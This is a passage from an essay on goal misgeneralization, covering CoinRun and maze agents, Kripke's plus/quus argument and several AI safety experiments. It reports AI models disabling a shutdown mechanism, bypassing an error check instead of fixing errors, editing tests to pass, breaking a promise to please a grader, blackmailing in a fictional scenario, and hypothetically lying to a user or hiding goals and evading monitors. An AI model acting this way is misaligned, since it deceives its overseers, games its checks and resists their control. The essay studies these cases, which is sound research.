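The CoinRun tie is an instance of a general trade-off. An agent that maximizes expected value multiplies probability by value, and different numbers can have the same product. Suppose two agents each have to choose between the end of the level and a nearer spot. The first thinks there is a 90% chance that the coin is at the end and a 10% chance that it is nearer, and values a coin at 10 in either place, so the end is worth 9 to it and the nearer spot 1. The second thinks the two places are equally likely, but values a coin at 18 if it is at the end and at 2 if it is nearer, which gives the same totals. The two agents will make the same choice, although the first has an unusual belief and the second an unusual desire.

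If we know what an agent wants, we can infer what it believes from its choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. At the threshold where it switches from one to the other, the two must have equal expected value for it, so we can put its values into an equation and solve for its estimates of how well the treatments work. Similarly, suppose we offer the CoinRun agent a guaranteed reward at the nearer spot and gradually increase it. If the agent values coins at 10 and switches when the guaranteed reward reaches 7, it must think there is a 70% chance that the coin is at the end. But if we don't know how much it values coins, a 35% chance and a value of 20 would explain the switch equally well.

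*Math for AI safety* also presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes this into a general technique. Under certain conditions, if an agent does almost as well as possible by its own utility function after every local change to its environment, its responses determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to it. The model is exact if the agent's choices are always the best available. However, the theorem doesn't determine which utility function to use. If the CoinRun agent's goal is to get coins, it does badly as soon as someone moves the coin, and the theorem doesn't apply. If its goal is to reach the end of the level, it does well in the same levels, and an observer could credit it with a fairly accurate picture of them.

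Even when we know an agent's goal, observing it only in its training environment may not be enough to predict what it will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients, some of whom have high blood pressure. They ask which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one level. They give two models of the world that both fit everything the AI has observed. On the first, such patients would do well 80% of the time with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. On the second, they would do well 40% of the time with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. An AI that wanted its patients to do well would choose treatment 1 if it had the first model and treatment 0 if it had the second, and we could not tell from its behaviour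 in training which model it had.

If the AI has instead learned a proxy for patients' health, and we know nothing about how the proxy relates to health, then we can infer nothing from its behaviour in training about what it will choose elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues prove that assumptions about this relationship can help. For instance, if the proxy is favourable at least 90% of the time when a patient is well, there is a limit to how strongly the AI can prefer one treatment to the other for the new patients, though the limit is too loose to predict its choice.

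Bellot and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to our ignorance of the mechanisms that produce the AI's decisions. A realist would agree, since this suggests that there is a fact we don't know. But they also say that they mean their models to represent an AI's decisions mathematically, not to describe how it actually works. An interpretationist could therefore accept every theorem and conclude that, if several models fit everything the AI would do in any situation, no single one of them is the AI's model. If the models predict different behavior in some situation, further tests could distinguish them, including tests that change an agent's beliefs but not its goal.

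Chalmers's classification of theories of content helps explain why interpretation often doesn't settle what a state represents. Some theories determine this by the information the state carries, meaning what it correlates with under suitable conditions. Others, including interpretationism, determine it by the state's use, meaning what it makes the system do. Chalmers says that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use works better for those but often leaves content indeterminate. Many philosophers therefore now combine the two. Information could help with the CoinRun agent if some internal state varied with the coin's position while the agent ran past it. It would then be hard to interpret the agent as believing that the coin was at the end of the level.

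### Language models

According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions lets us make a reasonable guess at the third. We can usually be fairly sure that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. A dog that creeps towards a plate of food when nobody is looking probably believes that it would get into trouble if someone saw it.

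We have no such list for language models. They might want to reduce their training loss, but the paper questions whether this is a psychological goal, comparing it to genetic fitness, which animals don't generally think about. We are also unsure what a model believes, so we know only one member of the triad, its behavior. The paper calls the attribution of goals and beliefs to language models "very underdetermined".

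The other two members are also harder to pin down than they are in animals. A few words in a prompt can change what a model seems to believe, or lead it to play a character who believes something else, and it is often unclear which has happened. A model that only holds conversations also does nothing except produce text. We can catch a person lying by noticing that they act against what they say, but if such a model contradicts itself, we have no more reason to treat one statement as its real belief than the other. Gopher's "What's 6?" is our evidence both that it takes 6 to be an unknown and that it aims to ask a question, and we have no separate action to check either against. The paper suggests that models that write and run software may be easier to interpret, because they have more opportunities to act against what they say.

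Even with people, interpretation leaves some details open. In the paper's example, someone gets to the office without their keycard and says they left it at home. They might believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which of these describes their belief exactly. With any of these beliefs, they would go home to look. The two readings of the CoinRun agent also predict the same behaviour in the ordinary test levels, but they differ over more than a detail.

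## Agents with no single determinate goal

Both readings of the CoinRun agent assume that it has one goal with one content. Suppose a man walks to a café every morning, where he drinks coffee and talks to a friend. The content of his desire may be *unknown*, if he goes only for the coffee or only for the company and we don't know which. It may be *mixed*, if he has one desire for coffee and another for company, or *disjunctive*, if he has a single desire that either would satisfy. Or it may be *indeterminate*, if nothing about him or his history makes it a desire for one rather than the other.

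If the friend moved away, a man with both desires would still miss the company while drinking his coffee, whereas a man with the disjunctive desire would be satisfied with the coffee. Indeterminacy is harder to detect, because when we can't find out what he wants, there may be no determinate answer, or we may have missed the evidence for one.

### Plus and quus

The best-known argument that a content can be missing, and not just hidden, comes from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "+" you have always meant not addition but "quaddition", or quus:

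*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every answer you have given fits both functions. You may feel that you are applying the same function as before, but Kripke asks, in a passage Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "who is to say what function this was?"

The sceptic challenges you to name any fact about your behaviour or your mind that made "+" mean plus, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains. He doesn't doubt your arithmetic or your memory. If even someone who knew everything about you could find no such fact, then there was no definite meaning for you to forget, and the problem isn't just about how anyone could know what you meant. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's skepticism about rules and meaning*, quotes Kripke's remark that it "may appear to be epistemological" in that way.

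Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They say that success on a finite set of examples, even unfamiliar ones, doesn't establish that a model has acquired the rule for further cases. In CoinRun, the training levels are like the sums of numbers below 57, and a level with the coin halfway along is like 68 + 57. One quus-like goal that fits both the training and test runs would be to touch the coin if it is beside the end wall and otherwise to run to the end.

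One reply to the sceptic is that what you mean depends on how you are disposed to answer. Kripke objects that people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. He also objects that this reply rules out systematic mistakes. If someone always answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6, we would like to say that he means plus but adds badly. But if his answers determine what he means, he must mean some other function and compute it correctly.

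The objection about finite dispositions has little force against a network with fixed weights and no memory. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues receive images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255. That allows 256¹²²⁸⁸ different screens, and the weights already determine how likely the agent is to make each move on every one of them. The objection about mistakes is as strong as ever, because a complete list of an agent's responses wouldn't show which of them were errors, and that is what the two readings disagree about.

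Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact makes "+" mean plus, but that we may still say someone means plus if their answers agree with ours often enough. By this standard, Ada could say during training that her agent wanted the coin, but would have to withdraw the claim after the test. The standard determines when she may make the claim, but not whether the agent made an error.

If the sceptic is right, no fact determines what anyone means by any word, and the CoinRun agent's goal is no less determinate than what we mean by our words. Dennett, who denies that there are deeper facts about anyone's beliefs and desires, would accept the comparison. To show that this agent in particular lacks a determinate goal, we have to grant that some states have definite contents and then explain why its goal state doesn't.

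### The actor and the critic

In the CoinRun network, the critic shares the layers that process the screen with the *actor*, the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates of future reward were highest at the end of a level, whether or not there was a coin. Langosco and colleagues also measured how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did, though the coin may have had some influence.

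They then put the agent in levels whose end wall it could pass through. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around the 35th step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor favoured the same place as the critic, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic learned different proxies. This could happen because the coin beside the wall ended each training episode, so an actor that would have continued through the wall received the same reward as one that would have stopped there.

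It doesn't follow that the agent has two goals. The critic's estimate is more like a belief than a desire, and someone can know which town has the best wages without wanting to live there. The critic also doesn't affect the agent's moves in the test. The agent's goal would be mixed if some state in the shared layers responded to the wall and sometimes made the agent stay there, but this never happened in 114 runs.

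The experiment does narrow down what the actor's goal could be. The different-goal reading covers several goals, such as touching the wall, reaching the spot beside it or moving right, and the runs through the wall favour moving right. Some doubt remains, because the agent might have been heading for the end of the level, believing it was further on.

### Whether the coin still attracts the agent

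An agent that ignores coins will still touch some that lie in its path, but Langosco and colleagues' agents touched slightly more than they would have by accident. The coin's effect on behavior is probably small, since hiding the coin hardly changed the reward of Shah and colleagues' agent. The effect grew quickly with more varied training, and agents missed far fewer coins when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

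The agent may have a mixed goal that combines a strong tendency to move right with a weak desire for coins. Or it may simply jump when it sees an object in an unfamiliar place, and sometimes land on the coin. It is less likely to have a disjunctive goal of reaching either the coin or the end, because it usually runs past the coin, and an agent with that goal would do better to take whichever was nearer. If it does want coins, it should leave its path to get them, and something inside it should track where they are.

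In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the agent's target was a piece of cheese, always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even when the number of steps was the same, so the agent seems to pursue cheese partly because it is close by.

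One layer of the network has 128 channels (grids of numbers whose positions roughly correspond to places in the maze), and 11 of them tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move where the routes split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value also often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze.

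This agent seems to have a mixed goal, a little like Soares's AI with many drives. It has internal states that track the cheese and steer it there, but it also tends to go to the corner. Since the channels tracked cheese in different parts of the maze, ignorance of the cheese's location doesn't seem to explain its runs to the corner. The evidence is incomplete, because the three distances leave many of the agent's choices unexplained and in some mazes it went to neither place. Trinh and colleagues found no comparable trace of the coin in their CoinRun agent, so we should be slower to say that a CoinRun agent wants coins just because it collects slightly more of them than chance would explain.

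### Keys that open nothing

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although this only delayed its reward.

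Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. On that description, the agent has a mixed goal, and collecting keys, which was only a means in training, has become an end. The agent may have learned to pursue keys more easily because it came across them more often than it received rewards.

The agent might instead want only to open chests and wrongly assume that every key will open one, as every key could throughout training. But the screen displays the keys the agent is carrying, so an agent that wanted keys only for opening chests could lose interest in them once it had enough for the remaining chests. We could test whether this agent ever does by varying the number of keys it carries while leaving the rest of the maze unchanged. If the number doesn't affect its behavior, the agent probably doesn't want keys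 only as a means of opening chests. Papineau's argument about reinforcement suggests that a creature that can't connect a means with its purpose may have to want the means for its own sake.

Sometimes the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys in the display, which it already had. If its goal is to get keys, it has mistaken pictures of keys for keys in the maze, so it may both have an unintended goal and misrepresent what would satisfy it. Alternatively, its goal may be to reach anything on the screen that looks like a key, in which case the keys in the display are proper targets that it can't reach. We therefore have to choose between the same two readings again, this time for an unintended goal.

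### The yellow gem

In most of these experiments, the proxy was a place, a direction or a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line that appeared in random places, so the agent could not rely on its position. However, the target in training was always both yellow and a line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent took the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

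The other 11% is weak evidence of a second, lesser desire for lines, because an agent can step on one object by accident on its way to another. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simpler maze, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. The original maze was different, and often hid the line from the agent, but the same caution applies.

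A goal of reaching anything that is yellow or a line doesn't explain the result either, since a red line and a yellow gem would satisfy it equally well. A mixed goal remains possible for some agents. The agent in question preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned about both colour and shape.

Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, but whether that makes the goal indeterminate depends on the theory of content. If a state's content comes only from which features led to reward, there may be no fact about whether the goal was yellow things or lines, since the rewarded object was always both. But if present dispositions matter, the agent's strong preference for the gem is relevant, even though training never tested it.

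An agent that is indifferent between two objects may still have a determinate goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in the red, green and blue grids of the agent's input. Two of these agents did not prefer a white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue grid. Their goal may have been determinate but broader than "white line".

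### Whether inductive bias settles the content

Someone who thinks that agents have definite goals can reply that training fixed the agent's goal before anyone tested it. Many goals fit the training levels, but the network's *inductive biases*, the tendencies that come from its architecture and learning algorithm, lead it to learn one of them. Langosco and colleagues think that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on these biases.

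There is evidence for such biases. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) finds that deep networks favour simple functions, and that even a modest reduction in this bias can greatly reduce their performance. Quaddition has an extra clause about 57, so we might expect a network that favours simplicity to learn addition instead. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) gives a similar example with lists. If we know only that a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it could turn [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2] or leave it unchanged. A learner needs some other basis for choosing between these.

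The reply does answer one argument for indeterminacy. Even if training never separated colour from shape, the trained network had a definite tendency to choose the gem over the red line before the test revealed it.

But architecture and learning algorithm alone don't determine an agent's goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the same ones for every agent, and the agents' preferences still varied with the random seed. They also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red grid showed the line. They expected these agents to generalize correctly, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A defender of the reply can add the seed to the list of determining factors, since the complete training process does determine the weights. But this makes the reply much less useful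 for predicting an agent's goal.

A bias also doesn't guarantee that a network learns the rule we have in mind. Barman and colleagues found that language models trained on addition were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had seen, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They examined six ways of building in a helpful bias. Many extended the range of numbers the models could add, but none prevented the collapse. Knowing these models' biases doesn't tell us whether to describe them as trying to add and making mistakes or as correctly computing some other function.

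Simplicity also depends on the language used for the description. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor is biased towards simplicity by some measure. "Bright in the red grid" is a simple description for a network that receives the screen as three grids, although a designer would more naturally think of yellow things or lines.

The agent may want yellow things, or it may want yellow lines and mistake the gem for one. A bias explains what a network does, and the agent does the same thing on both readings. In either case, its biases helped produce its preference for the gem.

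Some contents may be better candidates than others. On a view often credited to David Lewis, "tiger" means tigers, rather than animals that look like tigers from a distance, partly because tigers are a more natural category. This view might rule out quus-like goals, such as reaching the coin in some levels and the end in others. It is less helpful for choosing between the coin and the end of the level, since both seem to be reasonable candidates.

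### What remains of the choice

An agent with a mixed goal may want the coin a little and the end of the level a lot. Such an agent can run past the coin without making a mistake. The argument for the misrepresentation reading doesn't apply to it, because that argument assumed that the agent wants nothing else more than the coin. Its designers gave it the goal they intended but failed to make that goal strong enough. We can still ask what each of its goals is about and whether it represents the world correctly when it pursues each one.

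If either the coin or the end of the level would satisfy the agent's goal, the agent achieves that goal by reaching the end. It is then accurately pursuing an unintended goal, although that goal includes the intended one.

If it is indeterminate what the CoinRun agent's goal is, the choice between saying that it misrepresents the intended goal and saying that it accurately pursues a different one disappears only if getting the coin is one of the candidate goals. Suppose there is no fact about whether the agent's goal is to reach the wall, to reach the spot beside it or to move right. None of these goals is about the coin, so the agent still has a different goal from the intended one, even though there is no fact about which. If the candidates are instead the coin and the end of the level, there is no fact about whether the agent was wrong to run past the coin, even though it plainly failed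 to do what Ada wanted.

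## Telling the readings apart and choosing a repair

Both readings predict that the agent will run to the end wall when the coin is moved, so testers have to change something else to tell them apart, such as what the agent knows, what it can see, how skilled it is, or whether it finds out that it has failed. The predictions below assume that the agent has one definite goal and can act on what it learns.

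| What changes | If the agent wants the coin but is in error | If the agent wants the end of the level |
|---|---|---|
| Better information, such as a reliable map showing the coin | It goes to the coin | It goes to the end, perhaps by a better route |
| Better perception, such as an improved coin detector | It goes to the coin if it had failed to recognize it, but may still run past if it had a false belief | It runs past the coin |
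| More capability, such as better jumping | It reaches the wrong place more often | It reaches the end more often |
| Feedback that it has failed | It looks for the coin elsewhere | It carries on as before |

These predictions follow from the way beliefs and desires combine. The man who goes to the old shelf for butter will turn round if an assistant tells him where the butter is now, because he wants butter. A man who only wants to walk to the end of the shop has no reason to turn round when he hears the same news. Improving the agent's jumping doesn't help tell the readings apart, because under either one the agent gets better at reaching the same bare wall.

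An agent with a different goal may still change its behavior if it learns more about how to reach that goal. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the episode, so an agent that wanted to reach the end of the level and knew this would avoid any coin in its path. Langosco and colleagues' agents didn't avoid coins, but this is weak evidence against the different-goal reading because the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the agents never had a chance to learn that touching it could end an episode early.

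### Where the test breaks down

We can't correct the CoinRun agent by telling it where the coin is. It doesn't learn during the test, and the screen already shows the coin's position, which the agent may be unable to use. Feedback can fail in the same way, as it did with the agent that kept following its mistaken partner despite the penalties.

Researchers can sometimes get around this by changing the network's internal state. Mini and colleagues redirected the maze agent by replacing the values that tracked the cheese. Similarly, if some internal state tracked the coin, researchers could alter it and see whether the agent changed direction. But the CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues examined may have no such state.

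Language models are easier to inform. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which models did something alarming, probably for a harmless reason. In one, from Rajamanoharan and Nanda, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, from Singh, Gemini 3 Pro disobeyed an instruction to use only one tool when that tool stopped working. It complied when the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

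But a clarified instruction gives a model an order as well as a fact. The man in the shop might turn round because he wants butter, or because he does whatever the staff tell him. Asking a model what somebody else should do avoids this problem, because the question doesn't tell the model to do anything.

The same essay describes an investigation that used this method. Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model, had to add an automatic error check to some software and save its work, but the check found many existing errors and blocked the save. In 13% of runs the model bypassed the check without fixing all the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When the investigators asked about the situation in the third person, the model never recommended leaving errors in place. So it seems to have known what the task required and avoided the work. The investigators also let it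 choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it didn't choose a narrower review after leaving errors unfixed. They concluded that the model really was being lazy, but found no substantial evidence that it knew its developers would disapprove and went ahead anyway. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the essay, provides six environments for practising such investigations.

The essay calls a harmful action a *mistake* if the system didn't realize it was causing harm, and *misalignment* if it knew it was going against the user's intentions. The right repair depends on which one it is. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter.

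This distinction differs from the one between the two readings. A CoinRun agent that wants to reach the end of the level, and doesn't know what Ada wants, doesn't realize that it is failing to do what she wants. By the essay's definition it makes a mistake, although it has an unintended goal and no false belief about the coin. So a system that didn't knowingly disobey may still have had the wrong goal.

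A capable system may also hide its goal. Shah and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that behave identically in training. One does its task as its designers intended, while the other wants something else but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. If the designers told the second system that it had failed, it would change course at once, as an agent in error would according to the table, but it might have learned only what they check for.

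### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Changing what a model believes before a test begins can make the test harder to recognize. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out whether language models aim to please their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs in reinforcement learning. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that wants to please the grader behaves just like one that wants what the developers want. Telling a model that the grader and the developers disagree may not reveal its aim, because it can recognize the conflict as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

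Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if certain claims were true. They taught one copy of a model that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, and taught another copy of the same model the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

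Let *R*₁ be the proportion of programs with mostly single quotation marks when the model believes the grader prefers them and users don't, and *R*₂ the proportion when it believes the reverse. The difference

*R*₁ − *R*₂

is positive if the model tends to side with the grader. Because a proportion near 0 or 1 has little room to move, Højmark and colleagues mostly compared log-odds instead, using log(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)).

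They had to teach models that the parties' preferences conflicted, because models otherwise inferred one party's preferences from another's. In early trials that taught a belief about only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that wanted to please users might similarly follow the grader's preference because it assumed users shared it. The documents ruled out this assumption by stating that users wanted the opposite.

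To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

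They then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a training run that included no safety training. They tested every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law on three features of coding style, which required 36 separately trained versions of each copy. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

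In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep its word or break it to finish a programming task. The late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. The early copy's rates were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise were thus about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late copy, and about twice as high for the early copy.

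Models that had learned to cheat in training also responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed programming tests by editing them. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

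This design reduces the trade-off between belief and desire because the experimenters set the belief. Learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks led the late copy to break its word. That should not have happened if the copy wanted above all to keep its promises or to do what the leadership wanted, but a model that wants the grader's approval would behave this way.

The inference assumes that the documents changed the model's beliefs but not its desires. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after this training. The models also sometimes failed to recall what they had learned. In one example, the late copy remembered that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones, so it might have assumed that the two agreed. But in an example from the honesty experiment, it recalled both preferences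 and broke the promise anyway. The method also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

### When a better model of the world makes things worse

Improving the CoinRun agent's model of the world seems the right repair if the agent is wrong about where the coin is, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that this can backfire if an agent has the wrong goal. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. Its *transition model*, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), predicts the next situation from the current one and the agent's action. Its *reward model*, *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), predicts how much reward each situation brings. The agent uses both to compare plans and chooses one with a high predicted total reward. A better transition model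 should help it avoid blunders, but if its reward model is biased, it will also get better at reaching the wrong situations.

Suppose such an agent plays CoinRun, and its reward model predicts a reward of 10 beside the end wall whether or not a coin is there. At first the agent misjudges its jumps and falls into a pit in four levels out of ten. After its transition model improves, it falls in only one, so it reaches the bare wall in nine levels instead of six. Ada gets no coins either way. If reaching the wall did damage, the improvement would leave her worse off.

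The argument doesn't apply to every improvement in the agent's beliefs. The reward model makes predictions too, and its prediction of 10 at a bare wall is false under Ada's rule. Correcting that prediction could send the agent to the coin. Ngo and colleagues count the outcomes that a reward model robustly favours as the agent's goals, so on their definition the correction gives the agent a different goal. Someone who thinks the agent wants reward would say it keeps the same goal and gains a truer belief about how to achieve it. Either way, Ada has to improve the reward model and not just the transition model.

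The real CoinRun agent doesn't have two separate models that Ada could improve one at a time. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how much such networks plan towards goals they represent internally.

### Knowing what people mean and caring about it

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares thinks a powerful AI would probably understand what we want, but that the difficulty is making it care. He says he has often met people who dismiss his opiate AI as a "skill issue". They say a smarter AI would know that locking people up and drugging them doesn't make them happy in the sense we mean. GPT-4 could already have explained this. But developers might reward an AI for making people happy, separately teach it what people mean by happiness, and still find that it pursues something very different from the concept it can explain.

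Shah and colleagues give a similar example about an AI that arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she usually meets friends at restaurants, so the AI learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. When the pandemic begins, the AI knows that she would rather have a video call, but it still tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. More information about what Alice wants might only make it more persuasive.

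The best reply to Soares is that knowing and caring are different but often connected. If an AI wants people to be happy but has wrongly classified the drugged prisoners as happy, its problem is one of skill, and it should release them once it learns better. Language models may also acquire some of their values by learning about the character they are supposed to have.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide evidence for this second point. They trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. Models with better recall of the constitution also tended to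 blackmail less.

This evidence suggests that knowledge affects what a model pursues, which is compatible with Soares's claim that a system can know what we mean without caring about it. But the correlation doesn't show that knowledge caused the improvement, because the same training could have improved both memory and conduct. The stories also taught more than facts, since they described the characters' reasons and inner lives. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference remained even in the later model Claude Opus 4.5. Those models may have learned what Claude was supposed to value without fully adopting it, as Soares warns can happen.

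### Training that separates the goals

Designers can also change the training so that pursuing the proxy no longer works as well. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the percentage of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. With random placement in just 2% of levels, agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and higher percentages helped more. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure.

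A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner, and they varied the size of that region. The agents still relied on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large.

Sometimes training already contains the information needed to distinguish the two goals, but the agent doesn't learn from it. In Shah and colleagues' *Monster Gridworld*, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster hits an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

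Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so it usually made sense to collect shields. Later in the test episodes the monsters were often gone, but the agent kept collecting shields even when this meant collecting fewer apples. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, so in principle it could have learned that shields were only a means. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which did include situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

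One could say that the first agent wanted shields, or that it wanted only apples and safety but assumed monsters were always around. Longer episodes fixed the problem without anyone having to choose between these descriptions.

An agent can ignore the distinguishing information because doing so lowers its training score so little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this by calling a level *C-distinguishing* if at least one optimal policy for the proxy scores more than *C* below the best possible score for the intended goal. Other optimal policies for the proxy may still score well, since a mouse heading for the corner of a maze might find the cheese on its way. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a proportion α of the training levels are *C*-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, and training accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. They prove that if α is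 no greater than ε, training may produce an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner and never finds the cheese elsewhere scores 1 in those levels and 0 in the other ten, so its average is 0.99. If training accepts any average within 0.01 of the best, it may accept this agent. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of levels after training, the agent's average will fall to 0.10.

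*Minimax-regret training* judges the agent by its worst cases. The agent's *regret* in a level θ is

*G*(π; θ) = *V*ₘₐₓ(θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where *V*(π; θ) is the expected score of its policy π and *V*ₘₐₓ(θ) is the best expected score any policy could get. An adversary chooses the mixture of levels that gives the agent the most regret, and training looks for the policy that keeps this maximum as low as possible. Against the corner-seeking agent, the adversary would choose the ten levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the agent's regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels. The designers don't need to know what the proxy is.

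They tested methods that approximate this ideal in three gridworlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first and usually on a dish in the second. In the third, a mouse collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the first and third gridworlds and about 1% in the second.

The minimax-regret methods kept a store of levels where the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the highest possible score, and trained it on those more often. Some also edited these levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, all the methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The best combination edited levels and calculated each level's highest possible score exactly. It was robust in all three gridworlds at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried,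 down to one in 100,000.

That calculation is usually unavailable, so designers have to estimate the highest possible score from the best run so far. In the levels with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely got a high score by chance, so these estimates were unreliable. One method that used them did worse than ordinary training. The methods also needed some distinguishing levels to select from, unless they could create them through edits.

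The method also needs a reward rule that is correct in rare situations. If Ben used the method with his rule, an agent that ran to the end of a level with the coin halfway along would have no regret, so his adversary would have no incentive to choose that level, whereas Ada's would.

### Correcting a representation or installing a goal

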